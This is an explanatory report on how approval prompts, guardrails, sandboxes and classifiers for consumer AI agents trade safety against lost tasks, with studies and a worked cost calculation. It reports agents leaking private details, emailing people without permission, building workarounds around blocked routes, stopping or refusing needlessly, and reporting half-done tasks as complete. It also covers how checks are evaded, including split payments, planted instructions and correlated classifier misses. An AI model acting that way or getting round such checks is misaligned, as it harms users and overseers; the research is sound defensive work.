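Approvals that allow some variation need their own limits. Kodathala and colleagues let users tick "allow similar", after which only the amount, up to a cap, and short free text can change. Recipients, accounts and web addresses stay fixed, and the permission covers a limited number of uses. In their simulation, this option protected an approver who sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, because the software refused the change automatically. It harmed an approver who often agreed without reading, because one careless "yes" then covered several later actions. Harmful actions went through 70% of the time for that approver, compared with 30% without the option.

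Liu adds that approving an item for one purpose should not count as approving it for another. The volunteer may be happy with the wording of the circular but not yet want to send it. When a change does cancel an approval, the new screen could show only the difference, for example "Deposit now £350 instead of £400, because three people dropped out". The volunteer could probably judge that in a few seconds, whereas a full screen that looks almost identical to the last one makes it easy to say "yes" without thinking.

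### An exact copy of a bad decision

Tying an approval to a version doesn't make the reviewer better informed. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that a valid record doesn't show that the reviewer decided correctly. If the volunteer approves a payment to the account number in the fraudulent email, the software locks that number, confirms that it hasn't changed and sends the approved amount to the thief.

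Kodathala and colleagues' formal proof that their gateway runs only approved actions also depends on an explicit assumption that the person decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation. Without that assumption, the proof no longer holds, although the signature still matches the action.

Tying approval to a version preserves the value of whatever checking a person has done. If the volunteer phones the coach company and compares the account number with the one on the screen, the agent can't then change the number before the money goes out.

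## Abandoned tasks and the quality of finished ones

Suppose the volunteer holds the £400 deposit until they can phone the coach company, finds the office closed and forgets about it over the weekend. By Monday the company has hired the coach out to someone else. No money went astray, but the club has no coach. Protection can cost a user the task in at least four ways, and researchers have studied some of them much more than others:

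| How the user loses the task | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| The agent stops early or does worse work | How much agents get done with and without protection, in simulations and programming tests |
| The user gives up during the run | Complaints and time spent, but not how often people give up |
| The user switches the protection off | How often developers do so in one product |
| The user delegates less next time | What 20 students and 73 experienced users said they would do |

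### An errand assistant with and without its guardrails

The test closest to the club's errand is in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Wajo, which sells Fo, the assistant they tested. They built a simulated world of invented businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and simulated people who answer emails. Fo shopped, booked and wrote to people in this world. Another language model played the user and answered Fo's questions from the researchers' prewritten description of what the user wanted.

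The researchers ran Fo with its guardrails on and off, three times per task, with the same model, tools and instructions. The guardrails are checks that hold or edit an action before it takes effect, such as an email to someone the user never mentioned. The researchers measured completion on 104 errands. Another 60 tasks contained a trap, and Fo counted as keeping the user's trust if it did nothing the user hadn't agreed to. In 147 control tasks, acting was the right choice, so an assistant that refused everything would fail them.

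| | Guardrails off | Guardrails on | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands finished | 70% | 71% | +0.5 (−4.3 to +5.1) |
| Trap runs in which Fo kept the user's trust | 88% | 94% | +6.1 (−0.6 to +13.9) |
| Legitimate actions that went through | 93% | 91% | −2.3 (−5.9 to +1.3) |
| User replies per trap run | 0.77 | 0.82 | Not reported |
| User replies per control run | 0.40 | 0.42 | Not reported |

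The guardrails apparently reduced completion very little, but all three intervals include zero. The data are consistent with both no change and a loss of about four errands in 100. The improvement in trust is uncertain too, although the researchers, who were judging their own product, read every violation the scoring had flagged and found five clear harms in 173 trap runs without guardrails and none in 172 with them.

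Most of Fo's advantage came from parts of its harness other than the guardrails. Three language models with the same tools but only a one-sentence instruction finished 50% to 64% of the errands and kept the user's trust in 59% to 75% of the trap runs. Fo's harness did better even without guardrails, partly because it asked before accepting a new fee or a vendor's offer. The user also had to reply more often, 0.40 times per control run compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the plain models.

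A simulated user always answers, while a real one may be at work or asleep. If a real user missed one question in ten, about 4% of the control runs would stall, both with guardrails (0.42 × 0.1) and without them (0.40 × 0.1). This estimate is probably too high, because the simulated user also replied to progress reports that needed no answer. The researchers also judged 11% of the simulated user's decisions wrong and excluded the 32 runs in which a mistake changed the score.

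### Restrictions that remove what the task needs

A control can do far more harm to the work when it blocks something the task requires. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested nine security settings in six programming agents, all running the same model. They wrote or adapted 23 tasks and ran each ten times per setting. The material the agents read contained planted malicious instructions, so the results describe work under attack rather than ordinary use. The scores are the share of checks that the agents' work passed, not the share of tasks finished.

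| Protection | Checks passed without it | Checks passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Block listed dangerous commands | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limit the tools of connected services | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Limit which folders the agent can use | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Allow only listed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Filter suspicious text (one agent only) | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Send permission requests to a second model | 95.4% | 77.1% |
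| Treat the project folder as untrusted | 100% | 80.0% |
| Cut off the network | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% |

Each protection had its own tasks, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

Read-only mode, which prevents an agent from keeping changes, hurt results the most. In a task called Takeaway Ordering, which required lasting changes, Claude Code passed 82 of 100 checks without the restriction and 20 of 100 with it. Four of the other five agents also passed exactly 20 with it, presumably because only two of the ten checks in each run required no changes. The restriction had much less effect on the other task for this setting, an audit that mostly required reading. The six agents together passed 54% of the audit's checks without it and 50% with it.

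Cutting off the network had a similarly narrow effect. Of the 162 checks that the agents no longer passed, 161 depended on a connection. Their work on local code was as good as before.

The loss from untrusted folders came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in all 40 runs. The other four agents that offered the setting passed every check with it on. Sending permission requests to a second model lowered scores by 18 points on average, but by 45 points for Qwen Code and not at all for Claude Code. A setting's effect on a particular product is therefore hard to predict from its name.

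For the club, a ceiling equivalent to read-only mode would let the agent read the sixty replies but not edit the draft list. The volunteer would get a summary and still have to type in the changes. Controls can also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. For example, Zhang and colleagues' version check let through only 83 of 120 permitted actions.

### Agents that keep trying

Agents seldom stop early when a restriction makes a task harder but still possible. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest rules, agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved internet addresses, and could write only to a few folders. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they encountered them as ordinary error messages.

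Seven tasks became impossible. The results for the other 82 were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| The agent ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| The agent finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| The agent stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

A failed run counted as an early stop if it was among the fastest tenth for its task. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful runs with restrictions took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same tasks without them.

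The researchers ran one agent 100 times under each condition on a task where its success rate hardly changed but its median cost almost tripled. In nearly all the runs that cost more, the agent had abandoned the blocked route and built a replacement, for instance by assembling a tool from its source code.

This persistence rescues some tasks, but it can be bad for a user with a deadline. If the agent can't reach the coach company's booking page, the volunteer would be better off learning this after two minutes, while there is still time to phone, than after three hours of failed workarounds. Telling the agent its limits at the start might help, although Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this.

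The losses were fairly predictable. Before looking at the agents' results, the researchers replayed each task's published solution under the strictest rules. The solution still worked for 50 tasks, and on those the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that obeyed the rules, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A product's maker could run the same check on common errands, for example by booking a trip with the default limits on and noting where the process gets stuck. The volunteer can't easily do this, because they are delegating the task to avoid doing it themselves.

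The drop in success also varied by agent, from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 across the 82 tasks. However, Grok 4.5's average cost per task rose by 167% across all 89 tasks. With three runs per task, small differences between agents are unreliable. All the tasks were programming work without a user, so the figures are a poor estimate of how many errands a sandbox would ruin. The pattern of timeouts and wrong answers seems more likely to carry over to errands.

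### Corrected drafts and missing details

Protection can also make a finished task better or worse. In the Wajo test, Fo decided to send much the same unwanted emails whether its guardrails were on or off. When they were on, the software held the message and Fo asked the user, who could say no. Fo also included private details in its drafts, such as a relative's diagnosis. The guardrail usually removed these before the email was sent, and the rest of the message still served its purpose.

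In one task, guardrails made Fo's work better as well as safer. The user had told Fo never to copy his wife in on emails to vendors, but a tile studio added her to a thread about an installation date. Without guardrails, Fo kept her on copy when it replied in all three runs. With guardrails, it left her off and still booked the right day in all three.

Blocking a harmful step can improve programming work too. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents passed 29 more checks when the software blocked listed dangerous commands. Fifteen of those passes came from reports that no longer contained a secret signing key, which planted instructions had led agents to copy. Agents without such instructions would presumably gain less.

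The same privacy guardrail also made some of Fo's messages worse. Most of its edits cut information that the user wanted passed on, such as travel dates or a property's location. The scores stayed the same even though some recipients didn't get information they needed, so the 71% completion rate reflects only part of the harm.

A filter could remove the remark about epilepsy from the club trip circular and also the address of the house where the coach will stop, since both are personal details from a member's reply. Sixty people would get an email that doesn't say where to go. The volunteer might well miss this, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A line under the draft could list what the software had removed and offer to restore it. The volunteer would have one more question to answer, but it would require no technical knowledge.

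A control can also leave a task half done. Once someone from outside the user's organization joined an email thread, Fo's guardrails blocked its access to the user's task list and reminders, so it couldn't record a vendor's reply or set a date to follow up. On tasks that depended on such steps, Fo succeeded in 31 of 44 runs without guardrails and 28 of 43 with them. The difference could be chance, but the researchers saw this cause in the transcripts.

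A half-finished task is most dangerous when the user thinks it is done. If a control holds the club's deposit payment, the agent should report that the deposit is unpaid, and when the company needs the money, before it reports the updated member list. The software that held the payment can report the hold more reliably than the agent, which may report the whole task as complete.

### Giving up during the run

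A user might give up because a prompt is unclear, the agent keeps asking questions, or doing the job by hand starts to look quicker. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a paraphrased Reddit post from someone who had to supervise an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. The agent kept departing from the request, so weak protection can lead people to give up, as heavy protection can.

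Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing someone who had delegated a task. Of these, 15.4% described agents that kept running without making progress, 4.5% described agents that stopped too early, and 4.2% described agents that took a serious step without asking. Only 1.2% described agents that asked when they should have carried on.

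The shares can't show how common each failure is, so they don't establish that needless questions rarely bother people. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and nearly three-quarters of the posts that reported a failure came from three communities centered on programming. The ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants in the researchers' own survey had experienced each one.

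None of the studies described so far measured how often non-experts abandon a task because a control gets in the way. The programming tests had no users, and Wajo's simulated user could not lose patience. Yan's experiment with 113 people comes closer, but its simulated day took about two minutes, and participants had no task of their own to abandon. Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study of manipulative web pages ended tasks early, but they lost nothing by not completing a purchase.

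A proper trial would give people an agent for errands they actually need done, assign the protections at random, and record whether people finish each errand with the agent, finish it by hand or drop it, since these outcomes have different consequences. If 10% of people gave up without protections and 15% with them, the trial would need about 680 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yan's groups had between 34 and 44.

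### Switching the protection off

Some users keep delegating but remove the control. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in the mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written their own allow-rules, which let chosen commands run without a prompt.

An allow-rule can be sensible, for instance when it covers a command that only lists files, or it can be far too broad. Skipping all checks goes much further, although some developers probably do it inside a disposable environment where little can go wrong. The figures show how often users relax their protection, but not why or how much damage follows.

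They do show why the strength of a control and its benefit in practice can differ a good deal. Suppose a check stops 80% of critical errors and a quarter of sessions run without it. If errors are equally common in all sessions, the check stops

0.75 × 0.80 = 60%

of them overall. If half of all critical errors occur in the unprotected sessions, perhaps because people switch the checks off for long and complicated jobs, the overall figure falls to 0.5 × 0.80 = 40%. A milder check that people leave on could do better than either. One that stops 65% of errors and stays on in every session would stop 65%.

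The usage figures come from developers, who know they can switch the checks off and can often repair what goes wrong. Most of the people in Zhong and colleagues' reports who switched off a sandbox that got in their way were also developers. A volunteer whose product has no such switch can still get around the control by making the payment personally, using the details the agent found, or by moving the errand to a product with looser controls. Neither would appear in the first product's statistics as a disabled check.

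### Delegating again

How an agent handles one task may decide whether the user delegates the next. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline, writing to a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The agent wrote and sent the email to the professor without showing it to the student first.

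All 20 students objected to the missing preview, though most thought the email was adequate or good. One had explicitly told the agent to send it and still expected a pause before the final step. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorization.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the students could look at the result before acting on it and wanted little extra control. Their ratings fit a single approval step before actions with outside effects much better than a prompt for every action.

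Afterwards, no student ruled out using the agent. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many day-to-day tasks. On average, the students agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use it in future with the right safeguards, so a preview before sending would probably have encouraged them to delegate.

These are stated intentions after a 45-minute session, and nobody checked what the students did the following month. The emails went to a test account, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the students were more technically skilled than most people. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be more cautious, which is plausible but untested. Users who want to approve emails may also miss the mistakes in them. Given how many bad requests reviewers approve, previews might keep people delegating without preventing many critical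 errors.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents, most of whom worked in software engineering or research. Each participant read five short scenarios in which an agent failed, then rated how serious each failure was and how likely they would be to delegate again. In 187 of the 365 ratings, the participant had experienced that kind of failure.

People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who only considered it plausible, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. They also rated the failure as less serious and easier to notice. One reason may be that they had learned a remedy. When asked what they would change, they more often proposed clearer instructions or more checking, while the others more often proposed tighter permissions. One participant who had discarded an agent's unwanted changes and redone the work by hand rated the failure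 only slightly serious.

The result doesn't show that failures make people more willing to delegate. The survey recruited people who still use agents often, so it missed anyone who quit after a bad failure, such as losing fifteen years of photographs. The participants also used agents almost daily, which gave them many chances to learn that a failure is manageable, whereas someone who uses an agent only to plan one trip a year has a single experience to judge by.

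The kind of failure also mattered. Agents that bypassed a security control put people off most clearly, and participants' willingness to delegate to them again averaged 2.14 out of 5. Participants rated needless questions (1.93 out of 5 for severity) and early stopping (2.35) as much less serious than most other failures. This suggests that experienced users forgive an agent that is too careful more readily than one that breaks through a limit. Non-experts could differ, because a developer can usually finish a job the agent has dropped, but a volunteer who delegated the payment because online banking is confusing may have no easy way to complete it.

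## How the controls add up: a worked calculation

A control that stops too much and a control that stops too little both cost the user something, and one calculation can hold both costs. It starts with the agent's critical errors and follows them through the controls:

committed harm = E × c × s × v × a

E is the number of critical errors. The capability ceiling lets through a share c of them, and a share s of those get out of the sandbox. Independent validation passes a share v of the errors that get out, and the user approves a share a of the errors that pass validation. Because each share counts only the errors that reach that control, the number that get past all four is exactly E × c × s × v × a.

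The shares in the formula are hard to get because studies usually measure a control alone, on a fresh set of errors. Multiplying those published rates assumes that the controls miss errors independently, so that an error that got past validation is no harder for the user to spot than any other. Suppose validation misses 10% of errors and the user misses 50%. Multiplying the two gives 5% getting through, but if the user misses every error that validation missed, 10% do.

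The last share also needs care because some errors never trigger an approval prompt. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, an attack that split a payment into pieces too small to need approval succeeded every time. When the software also limited the running total, the attack never succeeded.

### 1,053 commands, checked twice

Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment allows a test of independence, because the company also ran auto mode's classifier on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked 6. The other counts follow by subtraction:

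| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

So 110 commands, or 10.4%, pass both checks. If the misses were independent, the number would be

1,053 × (910 ÷ 1,053) × (116 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 100, or 9.5%

At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, or about 5%. The gap of ten commands is large relative to the little that human review could have contributed, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in 100. The testers caught a larger share of the commands that the classifier had already blocked.

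The overlap could differ in a working product, since no tester worked with the classifier switched on. Users may read less carefully if they know an automatic check is running, or more carefully if they get three prompts instead of fifty.

### Why checks miss the same errors

Two checks can miss the same errors without sharing any flaw, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and both checks catch them all, while each check independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each check then misses 10% of errors overall. Multiplying those two rates gives 1% of errors passing both checks, but the true share is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%.

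Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between automatic checks on 560 agent actions that a good check would block. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Predicted to pass both | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
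| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplication works for the mixed pair but fails badly for the two models. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model overlapped about as much as two Claude models, which weakens the case for using another company's model to reread the sixty replies.

The pattern list missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in the part of the collection that covers cloud accounts and software pipelines. On another team's set of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the list and the models also overlapped much more. Because a formal test for independence failed, Yang concludes only that the main test detected no overlap between the list and the models. The study also didn't include anyone trying to get around the checks. For the club trip, the results still favor using a fixed rule for the payee and a model to read the circular over having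 two models do both jobs.

A check can also refer an action to a person, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as stopping the action. One model allowed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred 47 to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if all 47 count as stopped and 9.8% if none do. If the reviewer refuses some of them, the formula gives a rate in between. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of the 47, as Anthropic's testers did, lets 8 + 47 × 0.864 ≈ 49 dangerous actions go ahead, or 8.7%. A reviewer who refuses 45%, the rate for the conventional prompt in the experiment with 80 volunteers, lets about 34 go ahead, or 6%.

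### One thousand tasks

Assume that an agent makes 50 critical errors in 1,000 tasks, never more than one per task. This rate was chosen for easy arithmetic. Assume too that the errors resemble Anthropic's dangerous commands and that all of them have effects outside the sandbox, as a payment or an email must.

| Controls | Calculation | Committed harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Human gate | 50 × 0.864 | about 43 |
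| Classifier | 50 × 0.110 | 5.5 |
| Classifier and human gate | 50 × 0.104 | 5.2 |
| Ceiling, classifier and human gate | 50 × 0.5 × 0.104 | 2.6 |

The last row assumes that the ceiling removes half of the errors, and that these are no easier or harder to catch than the rest. Committed harm would stay at 5.2 if the ceiling removed only errors that the classifier or the user would have stopped anyway, and would fall to zero if it removed all the errors they miss.

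Yang found a real case at the bad end of that range, where extra rules for cloud systems cut the pattern list's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but stopped nothing that a group of three models had let through. The club's ceiling should do better because it can compare the account number with the volunteer's saved payees, which a classifier like auto mode's doesn't have access to.

The estimate depends most on the classifier's miss rate. The classifier missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach, which would raise the estimate from 5.5 harms to 8.5. It missed 81% in the independent stress test with ambiguous requests, which would raise the estimate to about 40.

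### Adding the users who give up

If each prompt makes a user give up with probability g, and a task has n prompts, the share of tasks lost is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

With g = 1%, a task with 18 prompts fails 1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17% of the time, and one with 10 prompts fails about 10% of the time. The prompt counts come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants saw 18 with per-action approval and 10 with automated review over a simulated day of several errands. For a single errand, 18 is therefore high.

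The 1% is an assumption, and no study supplies a better figure. Yan analyzed only complete submissions, which leaves out anyone who got tired of the prompts and closed the page. In the eight-person study that Zhou and colleagues ran before their main experiment, one participant who imagined checking every step said "I'd rather do it myself". That is a reason to expect some loss, but not a measure of how much. The result depends heavily on this guess. With 18 prompts, 2% of tasks are lost if g is 0.1%, and 42% if g is 3%.

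Selective approval can greatly reduce the number of prompts. Kodathala and colleagues tested designs that tied approval to the exact action. On 97 harmless tasks, these designs needed about 0.75 prompts per task, which would lose less than 1% of tasks at g = 1%. The approvers were simulated and never gave up. When the researchers added assumed fatigue to the simulation, the ranking of approval policies depended on the assumptions, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the important ones.

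### What a harm is worth

To compare designs, harms and abandoned tasks need a common unit. Let r be the number of abandoned tasks that would be as bad as one committed harm. Then

loss = r × committed harms + abandoned tasks

The table applies this to the 1,000 tasks, with g = 1%. It assumes that the ceiling ruins 1% of tasks by blocking something they need, and that the classifier ruins none, because the agent usually finds another route. Errors in abandoned tasks still count, since an agent can do damage before the user gives up.

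| Design | Harms | Abandoned | Loss, r = 1 | Loss, r = 10 | Loss, r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Human gate, 18 prompts | 43.2 | 165 | 209 | 598 | 43,380 |
| Classifier | 5.5 | 0 | 6 | 55 | 5,510 |
| Classifier and ceiling | 2.8 | 10 | 13 | 38 | 2,760 |
| Classifier, ceiling and 3 prompts | 2.6 | 39 | 42 | 66 | 2,650 |

The classifier alone is best when a harm is no worse than an abandoned task. The ceiling is worth adding once r exceeds about 4, and the three prompts once r exceeds about 200. The human gate with 18 prompts is worse than no controls until r reaches about 24.

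If abandoning an errand loses the volunteer half an hour, worth perhaps £10, three prompts pay off only when a harm costs more than about £2,000. Losing the club's whole £2,300 balance would exceed that threshold, but the ceiling already limits the loss to £400. If only one user in 1,000 gives up at each prompt, the threshold falls to about £210, and the prompts are worth having. The threshold would also fall, to about £240 at g = 1%, if better prompts led users to refuse 45% of the errors that reached them.

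The calculation so far leaves out the harm of disclosing the epilepsy note. If sixty people learn of a member's condition, that member bears the harm while the volunteer saves the time, so the volunteer's own r is the wrong value to use.

The assumption that the classifier ruins no tasks matters when harms are minor. In Olieslagers and colleagues' test of the errand assistant Fo, the data were consistent with guardrails ruining as many as 4.3 tasks in 100. With a loss of that size, the classifier would score 48.5 at r = 1, barely better than the 50 for no controls.

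### Success before and after the checks

The 50 errors in the example are hard to observe in practice, because a user mostly sees what is left after the controls have done their work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, therefore separates an agent's raw success rate, before anything corrects its work, from the corrected rate afterwards. If the checks catch and repair a share k of the errors,

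corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × k

In Azevedo's example, the agent's raw success rate is 0.667 and the checks catch 70% of its errors. The corrected rate is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 ≈ 0.90, so the agent looks 35% better than it is. Azevedo calls this masking.

Better controls mask more of a decline in the agent's own performance. In the 1,000 tasks, the agent's raw rate is 95%, and with the classifier and the human gate, about 99.5% of tasks end without committed harm. This figure measures safety, not completion, since the blocked tasks may still need finishing. If an update doubled the agent's errors, the raw rate would fall to 90%, but the corrected rate would fall only to 99.0%. Someone who delegates a few errands a month would not notice. They might conclude that the agent is reliable and switch off the checks, in which case 100 harms per 1,000 tasks would take effect instead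 of about 10.

Azevedo recommends recording both rates. A log of blocked actions isn't enough, because it includes false blocks and omits errors the checks missed. Staging makes it practical to record both, because the maker can, with users' permission, keep the agent's drafts as they were before any check and have people grade a sample.

The same equation shows how much of the work a check must cover to reach a target:

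share to check ≥ (target − raw rate) ÷ ((1 − raw rate) × k)

To raise a raw rate of 95% to a target of 99%, a classifier that catches 89% of errors must check at least 0.04 ÷ (0.05 × 0.89) ≈ 90% of the work, which is demanding for a product in which file edits skip the classifier. A person who catches 13.6% would have to check nearly 600% of the work, so no amount of such reviewing can reach the target. Azevedo tested the theory only in simulations, with a fixed catch rate and independent errors, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

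### A trial on real errands

A randomized trial on real errands would test both parts of the calculation that depend on people, which are what they approve and when they give up. If it only compares every control with none, it can show that the package works, but not which part does the work. It is better to switch each control on or off at random, independently of the others. With validation and an approval gate, this gives four groups:

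| | No approval gate | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Validation | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 2 and 3 show what each control does alone, and group 4 shows whether the two overlap. If the controls miss harms independently, group 4's harm rate should equal group 2's rate times group 3's, divided by group 1's. Testing a capability ceiling as well would double the number of groups to eight.

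The analysis has to include everyone who started, in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Suppose each group has 100 people with one errand each. Without the gate, all 100 finish and 80 get a good result. With the gate, 17 people give up, mostly on difficult errands, and 70 of the other 83 get a good result. The share of finishers with a good result rises from 80% to 84%, but ten fewer people get one.

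The person grading the results shouldn't know which controls were on, so they should see the final list, the email as sent and the bank record, but not the approval log or the agent's own report. Olieslagers and colleagues also began grading with the final state of their simulated businesses and mailboxes, but then used the record of the agent's steps, for instance to see whether it had asked before paying. That record can show an action the user never agreed to, but it can also reveal which controls were on, so a trial should grade it separately.

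The same researchers scored safety and completion on the same runs. On the trap tasks, Fo reached its goal without a violation in 85% of runs with guardrails and 81% without them. This combined rate is useful, but it weights a harmful run and an unfinished run equally, as if r = 1. A trial should report the two outcomes separately so that readers can apply their own r.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should also decide the largest loss of completed tasks they would accept. Yan set no such margin and so could not conclude that the three designs completed equally many tasks. If about 70% of errands succeed, the trial needs roughly 1,300 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points. This assumes one errand per person and no true difference between the groups.

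### Why rare harm needs large samples

Olieslagers and colleagues found no clear harm in 172 trap runs with guardrails. When a test of n independent runs finds no harm, the highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 172 runs, this limit is about 1.7%, or 17 harms per 1,000 such runs. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs repeated only 60 tasks. If the repeats added no new information, the limit would be about 5%. The finding of "no clear harm" also depends on how the researchers interpreted ten violations that the grading had flagged.

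Showing that harm occurs in fewer than one task in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a single case. Comparing two protected designs takes more, depending on how far apart they are. These are approximate numbers of tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the differences in the worked example, if each task comes from a different person:

| Comparison | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed per group |
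|---|---|---|
| Human gate or classifier | 43.2 or 5.5 | 260 |
| Classifier, without or with a ceiling | 5.5 or 2.8 | 8,500 |
| Classifier, without or with a human gate | 5.5 or 5.2 | 1,000,000 |

Only a large vendor could run the third comparison, and a difference of 0.3 harms would hardly be worth the effort. Planting a harmless imitation of a critical error in every task would reduce the million to about 46,000, though people may become more alert if they see such errors often.

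The automatic check can instead record its verdict silently while the person decides, which requires fewer tasks because each one provides information about both. Anthropic's comparison worked much like this, and 1,053 commands were enough to reveal the overlap. But only the randomized groups can measure whether people read prompts less carefully, or give up less often, when they know that something else is checking too.
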